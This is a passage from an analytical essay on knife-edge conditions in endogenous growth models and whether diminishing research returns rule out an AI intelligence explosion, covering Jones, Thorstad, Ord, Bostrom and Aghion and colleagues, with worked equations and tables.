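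Other studies also disagree. Ha and Howitt cite Ulku (2005), who estimated φ at almost exactly 1 using data from 41 countries between 1981 and 1997. Groth lists time-series studies by Romero-Avila (2006) and Lau (2008) that support Jones's empirical claims, and earlier ones that partly challenge them. The most direct evidence against the product-line models is a later finding by Bloom and colleagues that computer chips, a single kind of product, came to need 18 times as many researchers to keep improving at the same rate.

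A defender could reply that "chips" covers many product lines, whose number may have grown. Ha and Howitt cite Laincz and Peretto (2004), who found no upward trend in research staff per American business establishment between 1964 and 2001. But an establishment is only a rough stand-in for a product line. The chip figures measure progress on one well-defined quantity, so they are better evidence about returns to knowledge within a line.

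Ha and Howitt also answer the charge that their preferred model needs two exact values. They argue that fixing φ and β at 1 leaves less room to adjust the model after the fact, so the data could more easily have refuted it. Jones's model has more free parameters, and a bad fit can be explained as slow adjustment. If the two models fit half a century of data equally well, this is a good reason to use the simpler one for those data, but not to believe that its parameters are exactly 1.

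### Knowledge that never stops helping

Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003), in *Endogenous Growth*, defend fully endogenous growth by changing the shape of the ideas production function. In the usual version, the exponent φ is the same at every level of knowledge, A. They argue that economists chose this form for convenience. For growth to continue with a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate of knowledge only has to settle above zero as A becomes very large. Before that, returns to knowledge may be diminishing, increasing or alternating between the two.

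The condition means that one more piece of knowledge always leads to at least some minimum of new ideas, however much people already know. With φ below 1, the contribution of each additional piece shrinks towards zero. Dalgaard and Kreiner ask why a new discovery should become useless for finding other ideas just because many discoveries already exist.

Their example depends on the elasticity of substitution between knowledge and researchers, which measures how easily one can replace the other. With an elasticity of 2, the equation can take the form

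dA/dt = (√(aA) + √(bL))²

where a and b are constants. Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

g = (√a + √(bL/A))²

If L is fixed, the second term shrinks as A grows, so the growth rate falls, but never below a. If a is 1 percent and growth starts at 2 percent, growth slows to about 1.5 percent when technology is four times as good, and to about 1.1 percent when it is 100 times as good.

The same thing happens at any elasticity above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, growth in knowledge eventually falls to the rate of population growth, and it dies out if the population is constant. The usual function, δL^λA^φ, has an elasticity of exactly 1. Dalgaard and Kreiner see no reason for that value either, and they doubt that economists can ever estimate the true one. They conclude that nobody can say which kind of growth is more realistic.

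Groth objects that the example assumes exactly constant returns to knowledge and researchers together, so doubling both exactly doubles the number of new ideas per year. The copying argument cannot justify this assumption, just as it cannot justify Romer's φ = 1, because knowledge is nonrival. If we raise the right-hand side of the equation to the power 1.05, growth eventually explodes, and if we raise it to the power 0.95, growth fades. The model still needs an exact exponent, although that exponent now describes what happens when A is very large.

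If L is zero, the equation becomes dA/dt = aA, so knowledge keeps growing at 1 percent a year even with nobody doing research. This minimum growth rate does not depend on the number of researchers, so a research subsidy has no permanent effect on growth. Dalgaard and Kreiner acknowledge that policy has only temporary effects in this example, although it could have lasting ones with other functions. The example shows that growth can continue without population growth, but not that governments can permanently speed it up.

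Dalgaard and Kreiner also question Jones's evidence on policy. Growth may have stayed steady because several changes cancelled out. For example, higher taxes might slow growth while the public spending they pay for speeds it up. They cite a study by Kocherlakota and Yi that finds a negative effect of taxes on growth only after controlling for public spending. This is plausible for taxes, but it doesn't explain why a fivefold increase in researchers had no visible effect on growth.

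### The exact condition in Jones's own model

Jones's critics can also apply the objection to his own model, because a model with steady exponential growth must contain an equation of the form dx/dt = gx, with x raised to a power of exactly 1.

Groth traces this observation to Romer in 1995 and compares where different models put the equation. In Solow's model, technology grows at a constant rate by assumption. The equation is for capital in AK models, human capital in Lucas's model, ideas in Romer's, and people in Jones's, where it is dP/dt = nP.

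Growiec (2010), in *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities*, extends the point beyond exponential growth. A model needs at least one knife-edge assumption for its path to follow any given regular pattern, and a tiny change in some parameter can overturn its long-run predictions. Earlier work, including a 2007 paper by Growiec, had reached a similar conclusion for exponential growth. Growiec (2010) attributes the knife-edge requirements to the assumption of exponential growth itself.

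Jones's model requires ψ to be exactly 1 in the population equation dP/dt = cP^ψ, where c is a constant and ψ plays the role that φ plays for ideas. If the population starts out growing at 1 percent a year, it becomes infinite after 2,000 years with ψ = 1.05, while with ψ = 0.95 its growth rate falls to half a percent over the same period. Long-run growth in Jones's model is proportional to population growth, so it would also explode in the first case and decline in the second.

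Jones accepts that his model needs a linear equation, but argues that its equation for population growth is less arbitrary than the linear equations in other models. His reason, as Groth summarises it, is that people reproduce in proportion to their number. A town of 2,000 has about twice as many births as a similar town of 1,000, because couples in both towns have about the same number of children. The copying argument therefore works for population, although it fails for ideas. Groth adds that fully endogenous models also assume a constant rate of population growth, which may be zero, and need another exact condition that is harder to defend.

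This is a good reply to the charge that the two models are equally arbitrary, but it doesn't show that population growth will remain constant or even positive. Births can be proportional to population at any given time while the birth rate falls over the years. Dalgaard and Kreiner point to United Nations projections from 1998 in which the combined population of seven rich countries, including the United States and Japan, would be about the same in 2050 as it was then. In Jones's model, growth in income per person eventually fades if the world's population stops growing. Balanced growth would then describe the past two centuries at best, and a good model wouldn't have to reproduce it for ever.

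### How long an approximation can last

Jonathan Temple doubts that economists should choose between growth models by what they predict for the distant future. In *The Long‐Run implications of Growth Theories* (2003), he argues that too much emphasis on long-run outcomes leads economists to pay too much attention to knife-edge assumptions. Groth counts him among those who defend φ = 1 as an approximation to a true value slightly below 1. The accuracy of that approximation depends on the true value and on how far ahead we look.

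Suppose that technology is growing at 2 percent a year when a government doubles the number of researchers, who then stay at the new number. With λ equal to 1, growth jumps to 4 percent for any value of φ. The table shows how many times better technology is later on:

| φ | After 30 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 55 |
| 0.95 | 3.2 | 38 |
| 0.8 | 2.9 | 19 |
| −2 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

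If φ is really 0.95, Romer's model is quite accurate for 30 years, and its prediction after a century is less than 50% too high. If φ is 0.8, roughly the estimate for chips, the model is still close after 30 years but almost three times too high after 100. If φ is −2, the estimate for the whole economy, it is badly wrong within a generation. Groth gives an example from a different model, in which firms learn by investing. Setting a parameter to 1 when its true value is 0.8 can double the predicted ratio of capital to labour 60 to 70 years after a change in subsidies.

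Temple's point is therefore a better answer to the theoretical objection to Romer's model than to the empirical one.

### What "unlikely" can mean

Li describes the values that allow fully endogenous growth as a set of measure zero. If φ has any smooth probability distribution, the probability that it is exactly 1 is zero. The same is true of any other exact value, such as 0.5 or −2, and φ must have some value. Zero probability counts against Romer's model only because its conclusions about the very long run depend on φ being exactly 1, whereas Jones's conclusions hold for every φ below 1.

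The argument also assumes that the distribution is smooth. If some mechanism produced an exact value, that value could have a substantial probability. Few people object that constant returns to copied factories are a knife edge, because copying explains them, and the same is true of births proportional to population. Nobody has found a comparable explanation for φ = 1. Groth draws a related lesson from Dalgaard and Kreiner, which is that whether a condition looks like a knife edge depends on which mathematical functions one considers.

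The probability that φ is close to 1 depends on how we express our ignorance. Suppose we know only that φ lies between −3 and 0.999. If every value of φ is equally likely, the probability that it is above 0.9 is about 2.5 percent. If we instead treat equal proportional changes in 1 − φ as equally likely, so that 1 − φ is as likely to fall between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.01 and 0.1, the probability is about 56 percent. Neither assumption is obviously right, so anyone who calls φ ≈ 1 "unlikely" before looking at data is relying more on a choice of distribution than on facts about research.

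The word has a clearer meaning when it summarises evidence, such as the measurements of φ for the whole economy. The lack of any known reason for φ to be exactly 1 counts against theories in which a fixed number of researchers keeps growth steady for ever, but not against claims that hold over a range of values, such as the claim that growth explodes whenever φ is above 1. Rejecting that claim as a description of the real economy requires evidence that φ lies outside the range.

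## The argument that diminishing returns rule out an AI explosion

The estimates of φ for computer chips and for the whole American economy are both below 1. If the same is true of AI research, it may seem to follow that AI systems can't improve themselves explosively. The argument has three premises:

1. An AI explosion requires each gain in capability to make the next one at least proportionally easier. Otherwise the gains shrink in percentage terms, or take longer and longer to arrive.
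2. In many fields, discoveries have become harder to make as knowledge has accumulated.
3. AI research is not an exception.

The conclusion is that self-improvement will slow down instead of exploding.

The computer scientist Toby Walsh made a version of this argument in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He wrote that most AI systems have improved easily at first and then run into great difficulties. In his example, each improvement is half the size of the one before, so the system's intelligence never more than doubles. Roman Yampolskiy, who replied to Walsh in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), had himself written that improvements become rarer and smaller once the easy ones have been made.

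Walsh's example is more pessimistic than Jones's equation, in which technology improves without limit at any value of φ. But the sceptical argument requires only a falling growth rate, not an upper limit on technology.

### How quickly growth would fade

With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate halves after 1/((1 − φ)g₀) years, where g₀ is the initial rate. If λ is 1, φ is 0.5 and technology initially grows at 2 percent a year, the rate halves in 1/(0.5 × 0.02) = 100 years. With the economy-wide estimate of 3.1 for 1 − φ instead, it halves in about 16 years, when technology is only 25 percent better than at the start.

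| 1 − φ | Years until growth halves | Technology by then (start = 1) | Years until technology is 1,000 times better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Romer) | never halves | – | 345 |
| 0.2 (chips) | 250 | 32 | about 750 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 4 | about 3,100 |
| 3.1 (whole economy) | 16 | 1.25 | about 32 billion |

AI may start out improving much faster than 2 percent a year. If it starts at 100 percent, the times in the table are 50 times shorter, so growth halves after two years when φ is 0.5 and after about four months at the economy-wide estimate. Technology still improves by the same factor before growth halves, because that factor depends only on φ. A faster start brings the slowdown forward, so rapid progress today is compatible with the sceptical argument.

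### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, uses similar evidence to reach a more cautious conclusion. He says singularity theorists claim that machines will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are so far beyond people that human history changes fundamentally. Chalmers, for example, considers a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

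Exponential growth is often too slow for an AI explosion. At 2 percent a year, intelligence takes almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even doubling every two years, it takes 20 years. Most writers therefore assume hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a definite date. In a model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

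Thorstad stresses that such growth would also have to last. A 1960 model of hyperbolic population growth implied an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

To explain why AI progress might slow too, Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond. The first fish are easy to catch, but those that remain are warier and swim deeper. He gives three examples:

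- **Drugs:** a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s.
- **Crops:** rich countries increased agricultural research spending by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, but growth in yields per acre fell by 15 percent.
- **Chips:** research productivity fell 18-fold, as Bloom and colleagues found.

The crop figures imply that growth per dollar of research roughly halved in 20 years. The drug figures are harder to interpret, because they count drugs rather than measuring how much medicine improved, and stricter approval rules could explain part of the fall. Still, measured research productivity fell in three very different fields, which makes it hard to deny that discovery often gets harder.

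Thorstad doubts that AI researchers would escape this. They may be better than people at keeping track of a large body of knowledge, but easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking for them. He grants that diminishing returns may not matter much for modest progress beyond current knowledge. But even a small decline in research productivity would compound into a large one over many rounds of self-improvement.

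He also expects bottlenecks and physical limits to slow progress, and he doubts that intelligence grows as fast as computing power. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks.

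This last result depends partly on the scale used. On the Elo scale for chess, 400 extra points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so a linear rise in the rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Neither the rating nor the odds is obviously the right measure of intelligence.

### Two arguments for an explosion

Thorstad calls the claim of an AI explosion extraordinary, meaning that it has a low prior probability, and argues that its defenders need to provide correspondingly strong evidence. He finds that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom does so. He does not conclude that an explosion is physically impossible.

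Chalmers relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, which says that a given percentage gain in intelligence always brings a matching gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He supports it with the example of Alan Turing, who differed relatively little from an average person but designed a computer, while the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer. These are good objections, since one early success can't show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement.

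Bostrom models the speed of progress as design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. He supposes that computers have doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, which would mean that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to capacity. If AI systems then supply effort in proportion to their own intelligence, growth is hyperbolic. Thorstad replies that effort in chip research rose 18-fold. He infers that recalcitrance has been rising, and that Bostrom's model would then not produce even exponential growth.

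Thorstad is right about the effort, but his inference does not follow from the chip figures alone. The 18-fold increase is in the effort needed for each doubling, whereas recalcitrance measures the effort needed for each additional unit. After a millionfold improvement, a doubling adds a million times as many transistors to a chip as it did at the start. If that doubling takes 18 times the effort, the effort per transistor has fallen by a factor of more than 50,000.

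With φ at 0.8, recalcitrance is inversely proportional to A^0.8, so it falls only a little more slowly than Bostrom assumed. If effort rose in proportion to A, the rate of progress would be proportional to A^1.8, and growth would still be explosive. Thorstad's conclusion therefore depends on his separate claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power.

### The missing premise about research input

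The same problem affects the sceptical argument as a whole, because "easier" can mean taking less time or taking less research. An explosion requires improvements to arrive faster, but the evidence from drugs, crops and chips concerns how much research each improvement takes. Suppose the fish in Thorstad's pond become twice as hard to catch, but each catch pays for enough rods to triple the number of people fishing. The next catch then takes two-thirds as long.

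Diminishing returns rule out an explosion only if research input does not rise with the technology it creates, or rises too slowly to make up for the growing difficulty of research. Thorstad says in a footnote that diminishing research productivity is a claim about what fixed research inputs produce. He also acknowledges that many arguments for the singularity hypothesis already allow for it.

Automating research can offset diminishing returns. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows this with Jones's equation, in which a singularity becomes possible if AI systems do the research and their number rises with technology. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, but growth explodes in their model only if the feedback from better technology and higher output is strong enough.

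Jaime Sevilla of the research institute Epoch AI raised this objection in the Effective Altruism Forum comments on Riley Harris's *Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He argued that standard growth models predict hyperbolic growth, despite strong diminishing returns, if AI can replace people in most economically useful tasks and output can be spent on more AI workers. Thorstad answered that his paper never called diminishing returns a decisive obstacle, because stronger growth assumptions can always outweigh them. He had listed them as one of five reasons for doubt and then asked whether anyone had given a strong enough argument on the other side.

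Thorstad added that he was writing about a technological singularity, not an economic one, which he said economists generally regard as a fringe view. The two do differ, since AI could automate most work without being intelligent enough to overpower people, as Harris pointed out in the same discussion. But Sevilla's objection doesn't depend on the size of the economy, because the same feedback could operate within AI research. Much of Thorstad's evidence for diminishing returns also comes from studies that count research input separately, so they don't show what happens when technology itself increases that input.

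#### When research input is fixed

The missing premise is reasonable for human researchers, whose number can't outgrow the population for long. A better chip doesn't create more chip engineers.

It is also roughly true when AI automates only a little research. A program that writes code saves researchers time, but if people still have to choose the experiments and check the results, the number of researchers still limits progress.

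The premise becomes doubtful once AI systems can do everything a human researcher does. Ord describes models in which A is the computational efficiency of AI, and AI labour is this efficiency multiplied by the available computing power. If a new algorithm halves the computing power needed to run one AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many. Research input then rises with technology even if nobody builds more chips. Ord notes that this is strictly an explosion of efficiency or labour rather than intelligence, although the AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

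All this assumes that additional copies count as additional researchers. *Rebooting the singularity* (Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, 2025) defended the possibility of an explosion, and a commenter objected that identical copies lack the different ideas and training of separate people. A company staffed by copies of one engineer would share all her blind spots. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini replied that the copies could retrain and work on different tasks. He added that hiring more people also has a drawback, because employers hire the best candidates first and later hires are weaker on average.

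The commenter accepted that a few copies would raise output roughly in proportion, but expected diminishing returns after that. This is a disagreement about λ. A low λ weakens the feedback from technology to research, perhaps enough to prevent an explosion, but it does not make research input fixed.

### Impossible or merely unproven

Writers who cite diminishing returns may mean that an explosion is impossible or only that nobody has shown it to be likely. Without the premise about research input, the argument does not establish impossibility. But that failure doesn't make an explosion likely, because research input might rise with technology but too slowly to cause one. In its survey of critics, *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) keeps the two positions apart, listing doubts about growth assumptions separately from claims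 about limits on self-improvement.

The lower the prior probability of the hypothesis, the more evidence its defenders must provide. If the prior is 1 percent, raising the probability to 50 percent takes evidence that is 99 times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. One reason to choose a low prior is that sustained accelerating growth seems rare, but Thorstad's critics dispute this.

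In the 2024 discussion, Sevilla said that growth had accelerated for most of human history. Thorstad called this deeply misleading, arguing that the fastest growth ever sustained was exponential and that a move from a slower rate to a faster one is not itself accelerating growth. Ryan Greenblatt replied that a series of such moves over a long period sounds very similar to acceleration.

Ord reports a 1993 study by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the past million years the population's percentage growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. Kremer modelled this as hyperbolic growth. Better technology supported more people, and more people produced more ideas, so research input did rise with the technology it created. This is a precedent for the kind of feedback an AI explosion would need, but not for its speed, and the feedback ended when population growth slowed.

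The prior also has to be conditional on AI systems that can do research, since the singularity hypothesis assumes them. The steady growth of the past century is weak evidence about this case, because nobody could copy researchers then. But that growth record also gives no reason to expect an explosion, so Thorstad's demand for evidence remains fair. One commenter asked what would convince him short of an explosion. Measurements of λ and φ in AI research would help, as would evidence on how much of that research AI systems can do without people.

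Kirk-Giannini and Davidson distinguish a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one, which they consider easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. The abstract of a talk, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, similarly argues that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could still change AI capabilities quickly enough to matter for safety.

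Thorstad rejects this move in *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an Into AI Safety podcast interview recorded in October 2025. In the weak version, as he describes it, AI improves without accelerating growth or becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He calls this "an entirely different claim" that needs its own discussion, and accuses its defenders of backing away from what singularity theorists used to say. He also acknowledges that some researchers have built growth models to support the original hypothesis.

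He is right that evidence for the weak version does not support the strong one. But objections to the strong version may not rule out the weak one, even if the number of researchers is fixed. Suppose that φ is 0.8, as for chips, and that AI technology initially grows at 100 percent a year. The growth rate starts falling immediately and is down to 25 percent after 15 years, but by then the technology is 1,000 times better. With the economy-wide estimate of φ and the same initial growth rate, it is only about 3.5 times better after 15 years.

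## How an explosion can occur with diminishing returns if researchers can be multiplied

In the previous examples, AI technology improved while the number of researchers stayed the same. Suppose instead that AI systems do all the research on AI software, so better software also means more researchers.

Let C be the computing power available for research, or compute for short. Let A be the efficiency of the software, measured by how many AI researchers one unit of compute can run. Research input is then

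L = C × A

Ord puts this product into Jones's equation in place of the number of people:

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^φ = δC^λ A^(φ+λ)

Dividing by A gives the growth rate of software efficiency:

g = δC^λ A^(φ+λ−1)

With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A was φ − 1. It is now φ + λ − 1, because every gain in efficiency also adds researchers. If compute is fixed, growth therefore speeds up whenever φ + λ is above 1, which can happen even when φ is well below 1. For φ below 1, this condition is equivalent to r > 1, where r = λ/(1 − φ) is the returns to research effort.

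If software becomes 1 percent more efficient, the same chips can run 1 percent more AI researchers, whose extra work eventually improves software by another r percent. If r is 0.8, the successive gains of 1 percent, 0.8 percent, 0.64 percent and so on add up to 5 percent. If r is 1.2, each gain is larger than the one before, and the sum has no limit.

Measuring A as efficiency avoids having to measure intelligence. Ord regards the result as something of a lower bound, since it leaves out any gains in intelligence. He treats compute as fixed because he assumes that in an explosion, software would improve much faster than anyone could add chips.

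### Three values of φ

Suppose λ is 1 and software initially improves at a rate that would double its efficiency in one year. The table compares AI researchers on fixed compute with a fixed number of researchers who start at the same pace.

| φ | r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Years until software is 1,000 times better, AI researchers | Same, fixed number of researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
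| 0.4 | 1.67 | 24% shorter | 3.4 | about 150 |
| 0 | 1 | equally long | 10 | about 1,400 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 15% longer | 21.5 | about 4,800 |

With φ = 0.4, each doubling of software makes a further percentage gain about 1.5 times as hard. But it also doubles the number of researchers, so growth speeds up by about a third. The singularity comes after 1/(0.4 × 0.69) = 3.6 years, where 0.69 is the continuous growth rate that doubles a quantity in one year.

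In the model, software is already 1,000 times better 12 weeks before that date, and all further improvement happens in those 12 weeks. The equation must stop holding at some point in that period, if not earlier. Ord points out that a hyperbolic model can be useful even if it fits only briefly, because it may cover a very large range of capabilities in that time.

With φ = 0, the extra researchers exactly make up for the extra difficulty, and software doubles every year. With φ = −0.2, they fall slightly short, so the first doubling takes about 13 months and the tenth takes almost four years.

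These results also depend on λ. If φ stays at 0.4 but the AI researchers duplicate so much of each other's work that λ is 0.5, doubling their number raises their combined output only 1.41-fold, less than the 1.5-fold increase in difficulty. φ + λ is 0.9, r is 0.83, and each doubling takes about 7 percent longer than the last. There is no explosion, although software still becomes 1,000 times better in about 14 years.

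This case has the same r as the last row of the table, but its doublings lengthen by 7 percent instead of 15. So r determines whether growth speeds up or slows down, and φ also affects how quickly it does so. At φ = 0.4, an explosion on fixed compute requires λ above 0.6, so the disagreement over whether copies of one AI system count as separate researchers is very important.

### Where the knife edge goes

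In Romer's model, steady growth with a fixed number of researchers requires φ to be exactly 1. When the researchers are AIs running on fixed compute, steady exponential growth instead requires r to be exactly 1, which means φ = 1 − λ. Growth explodes if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1.

Jones's theoretical objection now counts against the claim that, once AI systems take over all AI research, software will keep doubling at a constant pace forever on the same chips. That claim requires r to have one exact value. An explosion requires only that r fall within a range, so the objection doesn't count against it. The objection doesn't support an explosion either, since a slowdown also occurs across a range of values.

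Romer's own case, where φ is 1, no longer gives steady growth, because the growth rate is δC^λA^λ, which rises with A for any positive λ. Even if AI researchers got in each other's way so badly that λ was 0.1, software that started with a one-year doubling time would reach a singularity in about 14 years.

Most models of an AI explosion don't rely on Romer's value. According to *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, a post on the theory of automated research, much of the work on AI and growth uses Jones's semi-endogenous approach, including two 2025 models of the feedback loops behind an intelligence explosion. These models start from the equation Jones wrote to avoid the knife edge and get an explosion by changing what L stands for.

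Temple's defence of approximations also applies to the new knife edge. If φ + λ is 1.05, software with a one-year doubling time reaches a singularity after about 29 years. If φ + λ is 0.95, growth falls to half its initial rate in that time, and software becomes a million times better. Steady doubling would describe either case fairly well for the first decade. In an economy that starts with 2 percent growth, the same deviations take 1,000 years to have these effects, so a misjudged exponent matters much sooner in AI than in ordinary growth theory.

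### When compute keeps growing

AI companies keep adding chips, so C is not really fixed. The argument that gave Jones's formula for long-run growth also works here. Suppose that r is below 1 and compute grows at the rate g_C. For software to grow at a constant rate g_A, the growth of C^λ must exactly offset the decline that comes from A^(φ+λ−1):

λg_C = (1 − φ − λ)g_A

Solving for g_A, and dividing top and bottom by 1 − φ, gives

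g_A = r g_C / (1 − r)

If better software did not add researchers, software would grow at the rate r g_C. The feedback therefore multiplies this rate by 1/(1 − r), which can be very large. The table shows how long software takes to double in the long run if compute doubles every year.

| r | Doubling time of software without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 3.1 years | 2.1 years |
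| 0.5 | 2 years | 1 year |
| 0.8 | 15 months | 3 months |
| 0.95 | about 13 months | 19 days |

Growth settles at a constant rate in every row, so none of them shows an explosion as I. J. Good imagined it. But with r = 0.95, software still becomes 1,000 times better about every six months. If r is below 1, progress can't sustain its own acceleration on fixed compute, but it can still be very rapid while compute is growing.

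Any value of r below 1 gives steady growth here, so no exact value is needed. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate keeps rising as compute grows, just as it does in Romer's model as the population grows. If r is above 1, the singularity comes sooner than it would with fixed compute.

The exact condition has moved again, this time to the growth of compute. For g_C to be constant, the compute added each year must be exactly proportional to the existing amount, just as Jones's model needs births to be proportional to population. Jones could justify his condition by the way people reproduce, but companies buy chips out of what the economy produces. Better technology raises production, so the growth of compute is part of a feedback loop.

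### The loop through output and capital

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and the Charles Jones of the knife-edge critique, works out when this wider loop leads to an explosion. It distinguishes a "Type I" explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but stays finite at every date, from a "Type II" explosion, which is a finite-time singularity.

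If machines do all the work of making goods, and technology improves at a steady rate that the model takes as given, the result is a Type I explosion. Output is then A × K, where A is the level of technology and K is the stock of capital, meaning machines and buildings. An economy that saves a fixed share of its output adds to K at a percentage rate proportional to A, so that rate keeps rising as technology improves.

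The example that bears most on diminishing returns has people and machines sharing the work in both production and research:

Y = A^σ K^α L^(1−α)

dA/dt = K^β S^λ A^φ

Here Y is output, L is the number of production workers and S is the number of human researchers, both of them constant. A fixed share of output goes into new capital. The exponent σ measures how strongly technology raises output. Aghion and colleagues interpret α as the share of production tasks that machines do and β as the share of research tasks. (This β has nothing to do with the number of product lines.)

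We can follow a 1 percent improvement in technology around the loop. It raises output by σ percent, which pays for more capital, which raises output again. If σ is 1 and α is one half, capital rises by 1 percent, then another half a percent, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of 2 percent. In general the total is σ/(1 − α) percent. Each extra percent of capital eventually raises technology by β/(1 − φ) percent. The strength of the whole loop is the product of the two:

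γ = σ/(1 − α) × β/(1 − φ)

If γ is above 1, each trip around the loop adds more than the one before, and output and technology reach a singularity. If γ is below 1, growth fades. Growth is steady only if γ is exactly 1, so the knife edge is now a condition on four parameters together.

Growth can explode even when machines do only half the tasks in production and half in research, and φ is far below Romer's value of 1. If α, β and φ are all one half, then γ = 2σ, and growth explodes if σ is above one half.

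Romer's distinction between ideas and objects explains how an explosion can occur despite diminishing returns. Doubling all the objects in the economy doubles output, and better ideas raise it further. This doesn't normally lead to an explosion, because nobody can double the number of people by investing. Once machines can replace enough of the people, investment can increase nearly everything that production needs.

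The example assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between people's tasks and machines' tasks. If the elasticity is lower, people become a bottleneck, and Aghion and colleagues' singularities occur only if machines do every task.

#### A wrong step and two correct proofs

The percentages above show why γ matters, but they don't prove that a singularity occurs. They include effects that happen only "eventually", and in an explosion technology may have advanced further before the new capital exists. The printed chapter included a proof that multiplied the growth rates of capital and technology and simplified the product through a chain of inequalities. The economist Philip Trammell noticed that the last step was wrong and supplied a correct proof, which left the condition γ > 1 unchanged.

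Jones (2026) writes in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* that he was glad Trammell's proof was not trivial, but suspected that a cleaner one existed and kept the problem as a test for AI models. In December 2025 he gave it to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, a language model from OpenAI, which produced a proof he called elegant. He published the proof on 2 January 2026, adding that he wished he had thought of it in 2017.

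The proof starts by replacing capital and technology with two new variables, u = K^(1−α) and v = A^(1−φ). Leave out the wear and tear on capital for now. Apart from constants, the two growth equations become

du/dt = v^n, with n = σ/(1 − φ)

dv/dt = u^m, with m = β/(1 − α)

Each variable now grows at a speed that depends only on the other. The diminishing returns are still present, now in the exponents n and m, whose product is γ.

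The next step is to eliminate u. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that u^(m+1) eventually becomes proportional to v^(n+1). (The published version takes a slightly longer route to the same relation.) Putting this into the equation for v gives

dv/dt ∝ v^η, with η = m(n + 1)/(m + 1)

This is the same kind of equation as the ideas production function with a fixed number of researchers, and it has a singularity if η is above 1. That requires m(n + 1) > m + 1, which simplifies to mn > 1, or γ > 1. Wear and tear on capital doesn't change the condition, because it grows only in proportion to u, and the other term eventually outgrows it.

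With α, β and φ at one half and σ at 1, for example, n is 2, m is 1 and η is 1.5.

The new proof also shows what was wrong with the old conclusion. In the printed argument, the growth rate of technology eventually exceeds A raised to the power (γ − 1)/2. This bound is always too strong if σ is 1 and φ is between 0 and 1. The growth rate still rises with a power of A, but a smaller one. That is enough for a singularity, though at a later date.

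#### Can the whole economy pass the test?

If machines do all the research, β equals λ. With σ = 1, the condition then simplifies to

r/(1 − α) > 1

Bloom and colleagues estimated 1 − φ at 3.1 for the American economy as a whole, with λ set to 1, so r is about 0.32. Suppose machines already account for 40 percent of production, which is roughly capital's share of income. Automating all research and nothing else then gives γ = 0.32/0.6 = 0.53. Each trip around the loop adds only about half as much as the one before, so growth does not explode.

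Even the pessimistic economy-wide returns allow an explosion if machines take over all research and account for more than 68 percent of production. Machines are assumed to account for 40 percent now, so they must take over another 28 percentage points, or about 46 percent of the production tasks that people still do. If they start with a third of production instead, they must take over about 52 percent of the rest.

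Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, reach the same figure of 0.68 in a different way. They assume that AI can replace people in all work. Even then, doubling the number of machines and AI workers might not double output, because land or some other input is fixed. They find that growth is still hyperbolic as long as a 1 percent increase in machines and AI workers raises output by more than 0.68 percent.

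An economy that barely meets the condition for an explosion may take a very long time to explode. Suppose that machines do all the research and 70 percent of production, with the same economy-wide returns. If technology is growing at 2 percent a year once the loop has settled into its long-run pattern, the singularity is more than 900 years away. If machines do 90 percent of production, it is about 80 years away. Doubling that growth rate would halve both times. If machines do all of production, growth explodes for any positive r, however low φ is.

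These calculations apply returns measured on human research to AI systems. Aghion and colleagues note that research productivity falls partly because people need time to learn what others have already found, and an AI system that can absorb much more of that knowledge may not be held back by this. But they expect, as Thorstad does, that AI would still run out of easy ideas.

Very fast growth may not require better technology. Erdil and Besiroglu also consider an economy with fixed technology that invests part of its output in AI workers and part in ordinary capital. Doubling both doubles output, so output grows exponentially and never reaches a singularity. Growth exceeds 30 percent a year if AI workers are cheap enough.

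They estimate that the hardware to run one AI worker would cost about $15,000, based on chip prices and a rough figure for how much computation the human brain performs. At that price, growth passes 30 percent if the economy saves about a fifth of its output, as many Western countries have done. The estimate assumes software as efficient as the brain, and the brain figure is very uncertain. Still, the example shows that one route to extremely fast growth does not depend on φ.

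### Two technologies that would each slow down alone

Better chips, like better software, allow more AI researchers to run, and AI systems can work on both chip design and software. Davidson and colleagues model a network of such technologies, in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. With two technologies, we can work out the condition by hand.

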